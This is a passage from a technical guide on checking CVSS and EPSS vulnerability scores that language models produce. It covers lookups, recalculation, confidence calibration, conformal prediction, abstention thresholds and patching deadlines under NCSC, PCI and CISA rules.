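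Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, tested ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1 on 384 flaws, using CISA's published answers as the reference. CISA doesn't answer the question about mission and wellbeing, so the researchers answered it themselves for three imaginary organisations, including a power plant. With twelve prompting techniques and three runs of each prompt, the test took 165,888 queries.

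The models did best on the exploitation question. Gemini reached an F1 score of 0.79 when the prompt included a worked example with its reasoning. F1 combines coverage and efficiency into one number between 0 and 1. Prompts with examples generally produced better results than those without.

The final actions were much less accurate. For the power plant, the models' agreement with the reference was only 0.06 to 0.10 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All four models chose actions that were too urgent more often than actions that were too mild, much as models tend to give CVSS scores that are too high.

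Even the 0.79 is weak evidence of forecasting ability, because the prompts drew on vulnerability data that includes the KEV catalog and a database of public exploits. If the prompt states that CISA lists a flaw as exploited, the model only has to repeat it.

### Better results on newer flaws

*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a February 2026 paper by the same group (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues), tested the same models as before, except DeepSeek, on 192 flaws from before the three models' training cutoffs and 192 from after them. The models did worse on the older flaws, even though memory should have helped with those. The average F1 score across all four questions was 0.393 for the older flaws and 0.437 for the newer ones.

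The researchers suggest that old information can make a model's estimates worse. Reports about a flaw change as people learn more, so the training text may contain early or conflicting accounts. For a newer flaw, the model has only the text in the prompt. If the researchers are right, a model might still rely on a remembered report of "no known exploitation" after attacks have begun.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The difference is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.075). The averages also come from 144 combinations of model, prompt and question that aren't fully independent, because they reuse the same flaws. The researchers couldn't inspect the training text. Gemini did worse on the mission question when the flaws were newer, whichever prompt was used.

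The two groups also contain different flaws, and the newer ones may have been easier. Ullah and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of differences in the records. Errors in the reference answers could also contribute. For example, CISA lists exploitation of CVE-2019-2861 as "none", although a public database contains at least a demonstration of an attack. If such errors are more common for older flaws, models would appear to do worse on them even if memory did not interfere.

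### Looking up the value and labelling estimates

An answer should give the EPSS value from FIRST's look-up, with its version and date, because a change in score across 15 June 2026 may reflect a new model rather than a new threat. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* describes a paid service that updates scores hourly, so a customer's value can differ from the public one on the same day.

If a model also makes its own estimate, the answer should keep the two apart. In this example, the EPSS value is real and the model's estimate is invented for illustration:

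```
EPSS probability:  0.157 (version 5, 8 October 2026)
Model's estimate:  0.30 (not an EPSS value; based on the CVE record only)
```

A flaw without a CVE number has no EPSS value, and EPSS has not scored rejected records since version 4. In those cases, the answer should say that no value exists. For a new flaw, it is more useful to ask the model whether exploit code is public or the vendor has reported attacks, and to request a link for each claim, because a person can check those facts but not an unsupported estimate such as "30%".

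## Using a model's confidence to flag doubtful scores

If nobody has published a score for a flaw, there is no record to compare a model's answer with, and recalculation shows only that the score fits the vector. A team with hundreds of such scores needs a way to pick out the ones a person should check. There are five common ways to measure how sure a model is, but few of them have been tried properly on severity scores:

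| Signal | What it assumes | Tested on severity scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each metric value | The probabilities match real accuracy, or past cases can correct them | In use, but with no published calibration test |
| Confidence in words or percentages | The model can report its own uncertainty | In use, but with no published calibration test |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Wrong answers vary from run to run | Apparently not |
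| Agreement between different systems | Different systems make different mistakes | Yes, with weak results |
| Conformal prediction | New flaws resemble the past flaws used to set it up | Apparently not |

### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that without calibrated probabilities, a tool has to treat a label such as "Critical" as certain. Suppose a model gives 200 severity levels with 80% confidence and 140 of them match NVD's. It is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. A single answer can't show overconfidence, because even a calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

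To be useful for flagging doubtful scores, a model's confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so calibration isn't enough. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini that Dixit and colleagues tested gave the right severity level for 69.9% of flaws. If it had attached "70% confident" to every answer, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

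The Brier score, a common measure, combines these two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a better Brier score therefore doesn't prove better calibration.

Calibration also depends on whose score counts as right. A model that assigns 90% confidence to Availability: High for the SAP flaw matches NVD's score but not SAP's. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of diverging scores, cites work in which language models learned the scoring habits of individual CNAs with over 70% accuracy. A model calibrated against NVD's scores could easily be overconfident when judged against a vendor's, so reports should name the reference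 for any confidence figure.

### What a bare 9.8 can hide

Take NVD's vector for CVE-2023-0017 and suppose that a model is sure of every metric except Privileges Required. The percentages here are invented:

| Privileges Required | Probability | Base score | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 9.8 | Critical |
| Low | 30% | 8.8 | High |
| High | 10% | 7.2 | High |

If a model gives Critical a 60% chance and High a 40% chance, reporting only its most likely answer, "9.8, Critical", hides the uncertainty. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because the average, 9.24, also looks like a firm Critical rating. And it rounds to 9.2, a score that no vector with Scope Unchanged has.

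Uncertainty about a second metric spreads the scores further. If Availability has a 70% chance of being High and a 30% chance of being Low, there are six possible scores. Assuming that the two metrics are independent, their probabilities are:

| Privileges Required | Availability: High | Availability: Low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 (42%) | 9.4 (18%) |
| Low | 8.8 (21%) | 8.3 (9%) |
| High | 7.2 (7%) | 6.7 (3%) |

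The chance of Critical is still 60%, because both scores in the first row are Critical. But the chance that 9.8 is the right score has dropped to 42%, and there is now a 3% chance of Medium.

### The probability of each metric value

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. With a model that reveals these numbers, a program can work out the probabilities in the first table:

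1. Have the model write the vector up to "PR:" and stop.
2. Read the probabilities of the next tokens N, L and H. Suppose they are 0.57, 0.285 and 0.095.
3. Divide each by their sum, 0.95, to remove the share that went to other tokens. This gives 60%, 30% and 10%.
4. Do the same for the other metrics, following each likely choice separately, because a later value can depend on an earlier one.
5. Calculate the score of every combination and add up the probabilities for each severity level.

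Some companies don't reveal token probabilities for their models. These probabilities are also less informative if the model reasons at length before writing the vector. By then, the reasoning has usually led to a particular value, and that value can have a probability near 100% even if the reasoning could just as easily have led to a different one.

To measure confidence in a longer answer, a program has to combine the probabilities of many tokens. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that the result depends on the method used to combine them, and that the answer's wording and length can distort it. A one-letter metric value avoids most of this problem.

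*VLAI* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) describes a classifier that CIRCL runs as a public service for flaws without a score. It assigns a probability to each of the four severity levels based on the flaw's description. In one example, a description that mentions running arbitrary code gets 98% for Critical. The classifier was right for 82.8% of its test set and about 85% of a set of recent flaws that received official scores only later.

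Bonhomme and Dulaunoy don't report whether answers with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. The overall accuracy doesn't show this, because it averages over easy and hard flaws. Anyone could check by saving the classifier's probabilities for new flaws and comparing them with the official severity levels once they are published.

If the probabilities are too high, past cases can correct them. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns each raw probability into the accuracy seen at that level, and isotonic regression does the same with a curve of any shape that never goes down. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, on questions unrelated to software flaws, confidence corrected this way missed the real accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points on average in four models, compared with 16 to 27 points for the confidence the models stated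 themselves.

However, correcting a model's confidence may do little to help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applied both methods to models that write code. On one of its two tests, the Brier scores improved a lot, but the corrected probabilities were hardly more useful than giving every answer the average success rate. The same could happen with severity scores. The model would no longer be overconfident, but its confidence would be about the same for every score and so would be little help in flagging the doubtful ones.

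### Confidence in words or percentages

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot, but an answer such as "likely Critical" is hard to use because "likely" doesn't stand for a definite percentage. The prompt should ask for a separate numerical confidence for each metric.

The system in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* does this for the first four metrics, and prompts the model to lower its confidence number when evidence is incomplete instead of inventing an attack. But the paper doesn't compare these numbers with the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether a 0.9 from this system means the model is right 90% of the time.

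Results from other tasks suggest treating even current models' stated confidence with caution. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on questions whose evidence was either easy to find or buried. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

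Harder tasks can widen the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open problems in geometry. On average, the model estimated a 61.7% chance of resolving each problem, but it resolved 10.3% of them. Scoring a software flaw has little in common with research mathematics, so the size of this gap doesn't carry over, but the result shows that a very capable model can still badly misjudge its chances.

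Newer models do better in some tests. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged whether other texts were faithful to their sources, and the newer models' judgements matched their stated confidence more closely. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result in the study and worse than older Gemini models. Newer models are therefore not always better, and a company that switches to a cheaper model should test its confidence again.

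Models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for rough estimates of unknown quantities, each with an interval that should contain the true value 99% of the time. On average, the intervals contained it 65% of the time. The researchers suspect that models base their intervals on only the middle of their range of plausible values.

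A chatbot's error range, such as "8.8, give or take 0.5", deserves the same suspicion. *QuantSightBench* (2026) notes that the usual confidence methods suit multiple-choice questions better than continuous quantities. A CVSS score is calculated from eight metrics, each of which is a multiple-choice question, so it is better to ask the model for its confidence in each metric and have a program calculate the range of scores than to ask the model for a range directly.

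### Agreement across repeated answers

A program can also send the model the same question several times and count the answers. If ten runs give None six times, Low three times and High once, the estimate is again 60%, 30% and 10%. This works without access to token probabilities, and each run can include a full chain of reasoning. However, ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and the estimate is still rough, with a 95% confidence interval for None of about 31% to 83%.

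Comparing a model's repeated answers can flag doubtful scores only if its settings allow some randomness. Several studies of severity scoring set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. The answers then hardly vary, so even perfect agreement doesn't show that a score is reliable.

Semantic entropy is a version of this method for free text. The program first groups answers with the same meaning, such as "no login needed" and "unauthenticated", and then measures how spread out the groups are:

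```
Entropy = −(p1 × ln p1 + p2 × ln p2 + ...)
```

Here p1, p2 and so on are the shares of answers in each group. If all answers agree, the entropy is 0. For shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, it is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. Metric values don't need to be grouped by meaning, because there are only a few allowed answers.

Entropy ignores how far apart the answers are, which is a drawback for severity scores. An even split between None and Low has the same entropy as an even split between None and High, but the first puts the score between 8.8 and 9.8 and the second puts it between 7.2 and 9.8. The share of answers in each severity level is more useful because it shows whether the disagreement matters.

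Asking the same question several times could also help to catch unreliable scores that a model gives from memory. A chatbot that gives 7.5, 9.8 and 6.1 for one CVE number clearly hasn't memorized the score. Consistent answers don't show that it has, because a model that defaults to a common score such as 9.8 may give it every time. If a published score exists, looking it up once takes less work and is far more reliable.

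The same weakness affects scores judged from a description. A model that always treats possible harm as actual harm will do so in all ten runs. Repeating the question can only reveal mistakes that vary between runs. Woo's planned study includes tests of both entropy and self-consistency.

### Agreement between different systems

Different models often share the same tendencies when they give severity scores, so asking a second model may not solve this problem.

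Jafarikhah and colleagues compared the mistakes of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They report that all six got Availability wrong for 28.7% of flaws and Attack Complexity wrong for 17.9%. The second figure can't be a share of all the flaws, because GPT-5 got Attack Complexity wrong for only 15.3% of them. The percentages may be shares of only the flaws that at least one model got wrong. Either way, the models made many of the same mistakes.

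The researchers then trained programs to combine the six answers. These programs saw each model's choice, the majority vote and how strong the majority was. For each metric, the researchers tried several methods and kept the best:

| Metric | Best single model | Best combination | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 76.0% | 79.1% | 3.1 |
| Attack Vector | 89.3% | 90.3% | 1.0 |
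| Privileges Required | 71.4% | 72.2% | 0.8 |
| Confidentiality | 75.7% | 76.5% | 0.8 |
| Integrity | 77.7% | 78.1% | 0.4 |
| Availability | 67.1% | 67.4% | 0.3 |
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.2% | 0.2 |
| User Interaction | 88.4% | 88.6% | 0.2 |

On average, the combination of six models was right for 79.5% of metric values, only slightly better than GPT-5 alone at 78.6%. A split vote could still flag doubtful answers, even if the majority is rarely better than GPT-5, but Jafarikhah and colleagues don't report how accurate the models were when they all agreed.

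The results from Dixit and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They compared the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini with their logistic regression, a much simpler system, on the same flaws:

| | Severity level | Full vector |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 61.3% | 39.7% |
| Only the fine-tuned model right | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Only the simpler system right | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Neither right | 24.2% | 46.7% |

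The fine-tuned model had the wrong severity level for 30.1% of flaws. For 5.9% of flaws only it was wrong, and for 24.2% both systems were. That 24.2% is about two and a half times the roughly 10% expected if the two systems' errors were independent.

Suppose a team sends a flaw to a person whenever the two systems give different levels. The systems always disagree when exactly one is right, so this rule is certain to flag 5.9 of the 30.1 points of error, or about a fifth. When both are wrong, they may have given the same wrong level or different ones, and the table doesn't show which.

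For every 1,000 flaws, at least 145 would go to a person. The fine-tuned model would have been right about 86 of these and wrong about 59. Up to 242 of the other 855 could still be wrong, an error rate of 28% instead of 30%. This worst case assumes that the two systems always make the same mistake when both are wrong. The real result must be better, but probably not much better, since most errors are off by one level and both systems lean towards high scores.

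For comparison, a simple rule that needs no second system would be to have a person review every Critical rating from the fine-tuned model. Only 48.7% of those ratings matched NVD's. This rule would flag 21% of all flaws and catch about 36% of the model's errors. Because Critical is the highest rating, it would miss every rating that was too low. A team should still compare any elaborate confidence method with a simple rule like this before adopting it.

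Disagreement between systems can flag some doubtful scores but not all. For CVE-2024-0003, the storage-system flaw, Dixit and colleagues list four trained systems' answers for Privileges Required. One chose None, two chose Low and one chose High, which was NVD's value. Anyone who saw that split would know to check the answer. For CVE-2024-0321, the description mentions only a stack-based buffer overflow in a media program called GPAC. All four systems chose a local attack that requires user interaction, but NVD chose a network attack that doesn't. The description doesn't say which is right, so the systems chose what is usual for this kind of flaw, and their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

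All four systems had also learned from the same NVD records. Large models from different companies share much of their training text, and Feng and colleagues found that they often share a bias towards high scores. A second system is likely to be more useful if it has different information, such as the vendor's advisory or the source code, though nobody seems to have tested this on severity scores.

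Dixit and colleagues suggest choosing between their two systems by agreement or confidence, but haven't tried it. At least one system had the right level for 75.8% of flaws, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would leave about a quarter of the levels wrong.

### Sets of scores with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and fixes in advance how often the set may miss the right one. The statistician Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it in the 1990s. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), it measures how far to trust an existing model rather than trying to improve the model's predictions.

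For Privileges Required and an error rate of 10%, one simple version works like this:

1. Take 999 flaws that NVD has scored and that played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, note the probability that the model gave to NVD's value.
3. Find the cutoff that 900 of these 999 probabilities reach or exceed.
4. For a new flaw, keep every value whose probability is at least the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 25%. In the example, that keeps None (60%) and Low (30%) and excludes High (10%), so the set of scores is 9.8 and 8.8. The cutoff might be 8% for a weaker model, which would keep all three scores, or 50% for a stronger one, which would keep only 9.8. The sets also get larger when the model is less certain about a particular flaw.

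The set then contains NVD's value for at least 90% of new flaws on average, even if the model is badly calibrated. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), this requires only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

In a test outside security, Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction to adjust their models' intervals, which should have contained the true value 99% of the time. The intervals contained it 65% of the time before the adjustment and 99% of the time afterward.

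The assumption is less reliable for severity scores. Since April 2026, NVD has concentrated on a few priority groups, so the flaws it scores now differ from those it scored before. A cutoff based on official descriptions may also fail on raw bug reports, which are harder for models to score. A team should set the cutoff using recent flaws described in the same kind of text the model will score, and reset it regularly.

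The 90% guarantee also applies to all flaws together, not to each severity level separately. Only 1.9% of the 2024 flaws in the study by Dixit and colleagues were Low, so a method could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. A separate cutoff for each level would fix this, but setting the cutoff for Low requires enough Low examples.

Errors also add up across metrics. If a program makes eight sets that each miss 10% of the time, the vector could be wrong for as many as 80% of flaws. To guarantee that the whole vector is right for at least 90% of flaws, each set may miss only 1.25% of the time, and sets that meet this limit may contain nearly every value. If the team needs only the severity level, it is more practical to apply the method directly to that.

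### Setting an abstention threshold

A threshold turns confidence into a decision. If the model's confidence is high enough, the tool gives the score, and if it isn't, the tool abstains and passes the flaw to a person. When the confidence is calibrated, the best threshold follows from two costs:

```
Threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong score)
```

Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and a wrong severity level wastes 80 minutes on average. The threshold is then 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The 60% Critical rating in the example falls below it, so a person should check what access the attacker needs. Giving the rating without a review would waste 32 minutes on average (40% of 80), more than the review takes. If a wrong level wasted only 40 minutes, the threshold would drop to 50% and the tool would give the rating.

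This optimistically assumes that the reviewer finds the right answer, even though people often disagree about CVSS scores. It also treats all errors as equally serious. A flaw rated too low may go unfixed for months, while one rated too high mostly wastes time. A team that worries more about underrated flaws can require higher confidence before it accepts a Medium or Low rating.

The formula fails if the model's confidence isn't calibrated. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that if an overconfident model abstains below 75% confidence, it will still give some answers that are less than 75% likely to be right. A 90% threshold would have let through almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the test with buried evidence, and nearly a fifth of those were wrong.

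It is safer to set the threshold from results:

1. Collect recent flaws that the team's chosen source has scored, preferably ones published after the model's training cutoff, and remove the CVE numbers.
2. Have the model score them and record its confidence.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many flaws the tool would still score and how many of those scores would be wrong.
4. Pick the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate.
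5. Check it on a second batch of flaws, and repeat the test after any change of model or prompt.

This method works with uncalibrated confidence figures, as long as right answers tend to have higher figures than wrong ones. For the same reason, Platt scaling can't improve a poor signal. It changes the figures but not the order of the answers, so the same answers still rank lowest.

*Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* gives a good example of step 4, though it filters sentences instead of scores. Its classifier deletes a sentence only if it is confident enough that the sentence is irrelevant. The researchers tried five confidence thresholds on separate validation data and chose the strictest, 90%, because they considered losing evidence worse than keeping irrelevant sentences. On the test data, the filter lost only 0.7% of the relevant sentences, but about 30% of what it kept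 was irrelevant.

If no sentences are left, the system returns "EMPTY_EVIDENCE" instead of a vector. This happened for 6 of 851 reports. The rule adds almost no overhead and stops the tool from inventing a score when it has no evidence, but it can't catch many errors, because most wrong scores come from reports that contain some evidence.

A stricter threshold catches more errors but creates more work. If it flags 300 of every 1,000 flaws, reviewing those 300 at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. The flagged flaws will tend to have short or vague descriptions, and some will be severe, so a flaw awaiting review shouldn't drop to the bottom of the queue because it has no score.

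It isn't clear how much the flags help reviewers. None of the 23 studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed tested whether a model's explanations change analysts' decisions, or whether analysts trust the model more when it is more reliable. A reviewer who sees "60% Critical" may approve the 9.8 without checking it. The tool could instead show the three possible values for Privileges Required and have the reviewer choose the one the evidence supports.

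## Combining the checks before a score is used

Chopra and colleagues recommend cross-checking answers against outside references and having models report their confidence, but they don't say which to do first. Starting with confidence would waste time, because a reviewer could spend 20 minutes on a doubtful score that an automated look-up settles in a second.

### The procedure

1. Note the CVE number, the figure, the CVSS version and the source that the answer claims. If the version or source is missing, ask for it.
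2. Look up the record, and check its status and description. If the claimed source has published exactly that figure, go to step 7. If it has published a different one, use the published figure and go to step 7. If only another official source has a score, use that score under its own name.
3. If no official score exists, test whether the figure and the vector are possible in that version.
4. Recalculate the base score, subscores and severity level from the vector.
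5. Have the model quote the words that support each metric. Mark a metric as undetermined if the text doesn't settle it, and calculate the range of possible scores.
6. Send the case to a person if the model's confidence is below the team's threshold, or if the possible scores fall on both sides of a limit that sets a deadline.
7. Store the score with its version, vector, source, date and status.

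The order follows from what each check costs and what a pass can prove:

| Check | Cost | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up | About a second by program, a minute or two by hand | The named organisation published this figure |
| Range and format | Almost nothing | The figure is possible |
| Recalculation | Almost nothing | The figure fits the vector |
| Evidence review | Several minutes of a person's time | A reviewer finds that the text supports each value |
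| Confidence | Sometimes several extra model runs | Nothing about a single score, but it helps to rank cases |

A range test takes even less work than a look-up, so a program could run it first. But it can only reject a figure, and the team would still need the look-up to find the right one. Recalculation adds little once a figure matches NVD's, because NVD's scores reliably follow the formula.

### A wrong answer about the SAP flaw

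Suppose a chatbot answers that CVE-2023-0017 has a base score of 9.1, an exploitability score of 8.6 and an impact score of 5.9, but gives no vector. When the user asks for the version and source (step 1), it replies "CVSS v3.1, from NVD".

The look-up in step 2 settles the matter:

| Figure | Chatbot | NVD | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 9.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Exploitability subscore | 8.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
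| Impact subscore | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Only the impact subscore is right. The team can replace the other two figures with NVD's and go straight to step 7. The remaining checks are still worth running here because they show what a team could learn if the database were offline.

The 8.6 fails the range test because v3.1 exploitability never exceeds 3.9. The chatbot can't have taken all three figures from a v2 record either, because 5.9 isn't a possible impact subscore in v2, where the nearest values are 4.9 and 6.4. No version allows both subscores, so at least one of them is in the wrong place or made up.

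Step 4 normally needs a vector, but the formula rules out the other pair of figures without one. In v3.1, an impact subscore of 5.9 occurs only with Scope Unchanged and all three impacts High. The two highest base scores for such a flaw are 9.8 and 8.8, so a base score of 9.1 can't occur with an impact subscore of 5.9.

The base score would be 9.1 if Availability were None instead of High, because the impact subscore would drop to 5.2. The chatbot may have overlooked the loss of service, which the description mentions, or it may have made up the number, and a reader can't tell which from the answer.

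Steps 5 and 6 don't apply, because an official score exists. Even if the chatbot were 99% confident in its answer, 9.1 would still not be NVD's score.

The stored entry might look like this:

```
CVE number:     CVE-2023-0017
Base score:     9.8 (CVSS v3.1)
Vector:         copied in full from NVD's record
Source:         NVD
Other scores:   9.4 (SAP, CVSS v3.1)
Record:         published; last modified by NVD 17 June 2026
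Looked up:      8 October 2026
Status:         matches the published record
```

The last-modified date comes from NVD's page for the flaw. If it changes, a program can repeat the look-up automatically.

### A flaw that nobody has scored

The second case, which Feng and colleagues used in their later test, is a bug-bounty report about a missing password check. When a report like this arrives, no official score exists yet. Two organisations have since scored this flaw, so we can see how much was at stake.

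The report showed that users could change their account's e-mail address without entering a password. Suppose a model reads it and answers "8.0, High" with the v3.1 vector AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:N.

1. The model presents the score as its own estimate, so there is no publisher to confirm it with.
2. The flaw has no CVE number. A search for the product in the CVE list and the vendor's advisories finds nothing, which is normal for a new report.
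3. The vector has all eight metrics, and 8.0 is a possible score.
4. The subscores add up to 8.012, which v3.1 rounds up to 8.1. The model used ordinary rounding.
5. The report supports a change of e-mail address, but the two High impacts depend on an account takeover, which the researcher never claimed. Confidentiality and Integrity are therefore undetermined.
6. With both impacts Low, the score is 5.4. With one High and one Low it is 7.1, and with both High it is 8.1. The range includes Medium and High, so the case goes to a person even if the model is 95% confident.
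7. The team stores "5.4 to 8.1, estimate, not published", the vector, the open question, and a date for the next look-up.

The reviewer can now ask the vendor whether someone who has changed the address can reset the password without any other check. The vendor can test that in a few minutes. The reviewer should also ask how an attacker gets into the victim's logged-in session, because the answer could change several of the first four metrics.

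Huntr's published score for this flaw is 8.1, which Feng and colleagues note includes the effect of the account takeover. NVD's score is 3.5, below the range. Working out the range for two metrics can't protect a team from a different reading of the other metrics.

### Which check catches which error

This table assumes that the answer includes a vector and that the look-up covers the source, version and date. "Confidence" includes disagreement between repeated answers.

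| Error | Look-up | Range and format | Recalculation | Evidence review | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score for a flaw that has an official one | Catches | May catch | May catch | May catch | May catch |
| Real score, wrong organisation named | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | May catch |
| Subscore copied from another field or version | Catches | May catch | Catches | Misses | May catch |
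| Published score that has since changed | Catches | Misses | Misses | May catch | Misses |
| Invented EPSS value | Catches | May catch | Misses | Misses | May catch |
| Arithmetic error in the model's own estimate | Misses | May catch | Catches | Misses | May catch |
| Wrong metric in the model's own estimate | Misses | Misses | Misses | May catch | May catch |
| Score from another flaw's record | May catch | Misses | Misses | May catch | May catch |
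| Official score that misjudges the flaw | May catch | Misses | Misses | May catch | Misses |
| Official score for a flaw that doesn't exist | Misses | Misses | Misses | May catch | Misses |

No check is certain to catch the last four errors. Someone has to read the description, compare two official scores or look at the code. Reading the description alone probably wouldn't have exposed the fake SQLite flaws either, because the advisories were written to sound real.

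### When a small error changes a deadline

An error of 0.1 can matter more than an error of two points if it crosses a limit in a rule.

Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme for basic security, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes its requirements. Under the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), an organisation must install an update within 14 days of its release in any of these cases:

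- the vendor describes the flaws it fixes as critical or high risk
- it fixes a flaw with a CVSS v3 base score of 7 or above
- the vendor gives no details of how severe the flaws are

The subscores for a flaw with the vector AV:L/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H add up to 6.921, which rounds up to the correct score of 7.0, so the 14-day limit applies. A model that rounds to the nearest tenth gets 6.9, and an organisation that relies on this score could miss the deadline. According to IASME's *Important Update*, assessors have marked timely security updates more strictly since April 2026.

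Under the third condition, if the vendor gives no severity, that is a reason to install the update within 14 days. A team therefore can't delay the update because a chatbot gave it a score of 6.5.

The limit is lower for companies that handle payment cards. Young writes in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* that a scan of internet-facing systems passes only if the company has resolved every flaw that scores 4.0 or more. A company needs a passing scan at least once every three months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024).

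The missing password check shows how much can depend on the choice of score. If the score alone decided the outcome, these would be the results:

| Score | Where it came from | Cyber Essentials | Payment-card scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | NVD | No 14-day limit | Pass |
| 4.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, report in separate fields | No 14-day limit | Fail |
| 6.1 | Claude Opus 5.5, original report | No 14-day limit | Fail |
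| 8.1 | Huntr | 14 days | Fail |

Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate* lists the order in which the payment-card rules accept scores: NVD's v3.1 score, then its v3.0 score, then its v2 score, and finally a v3.1 score that the scanning company calculates. The flaw would therefore pass with NVD's score of 3.5. The software vendor's score isn't on the list. Since NVD now scores only about one new flaw in eight, scanning companies probably have to calculate many scores themselves, and they may be tempted to use a language model.

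The score doesn't always decide whether a scan passes, though. Praetorian's tool fails certain types of flaw whatever they score, while under Qualys' *PCI Pass/Fail Criteria* a flaw that only lets an attacker block a service passes even with a high score. A model can therefore give the right score and still get the scan result wrong.

For internal systems, the payment-card rules let each company rank flaws itself. Young explains that the company then has one month to install patches for those it ranks as critical. A company that adopts a model's inflated Critical ratings gives itself deadlines that the rules wouldn't otherwise require.

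### A rule that doesn't use CVSS

In June, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a patching directive for US federal agencies. It bases deadlines on four facts: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they gain. Agencies must follow the deadlines starting 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for certifying cloud services.

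The base score doesn't affect these deadlines, so it makes no difference here whether a chatbot gives the SAP flaw 9.1 or 9.8. An error in one of the four facts can make a large difference. The CVE Program's record has CISA's ratings for automation ("yes") and technical impact ("partial"). This table applies the decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* to those ratings and to three possible mistakes:

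| What the chatbot claims about the SAP flaw | System publicly exposed | System not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: not in KEV, automatable, partial impact | 14 days | 60 days |
| Wrong: total impact | 3 days | 60 days |
| Wrong: not automatable | 60 days | Next system upgrade |
| Wrong: listed in KEV | 3 days | 14 days |

A model could easily make the mistake in the second row, because a flaw with three High impacts sounds like one that gives an attacker total control. The ratings for this flaw are public, so looking them up would expose the mistake.

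VulnCheck found that only 45.8% of CVE records have these ratings from CISA, which leaves agencies to judge the rest. Al Haddad and colleagues' poor results for the power plant are a reason not to leave that judgment to a chatbot. FedRAMP has a simpler rule for cloud providers. They must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence otherwise.

### Overrating and underrating

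Underrating a single flaw is worse than overrating it, because the flaw may go unfixed and the company may pass a scan it should have failed.

Overrating also becomes dangerous across a whole list of flaws, because milder flaws can take time away from urgent ones. Suppose 40 flaws need fixing within two weeks and a team can fix 50 in that time, enough to cover them all. If a model's inflated scores add 30 milder flaws to the urgent list, the team has 70 to fix. If it can't tell them apart, it will fix about 29 of the original 40 on time and leave about 11 open.

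Organisations have limited capacity to fix flaws. Tenable cites a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than the year before, when they fixed 38%. CISA's directive tells agencies to defer lower-risk flaws so that they can fix dangerous ones faster.

Most models in the earlier studies tend to score flaws too high, so a team will probably see more overrated flaws than underrated ones. But if it reviews only the High and Critical ratings, it will miss flaws wrongly rated Low or Medium. A person should therefore also review a few randomly chosen Low and Medium ratings.

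### A deployment at Siemens Healthineers

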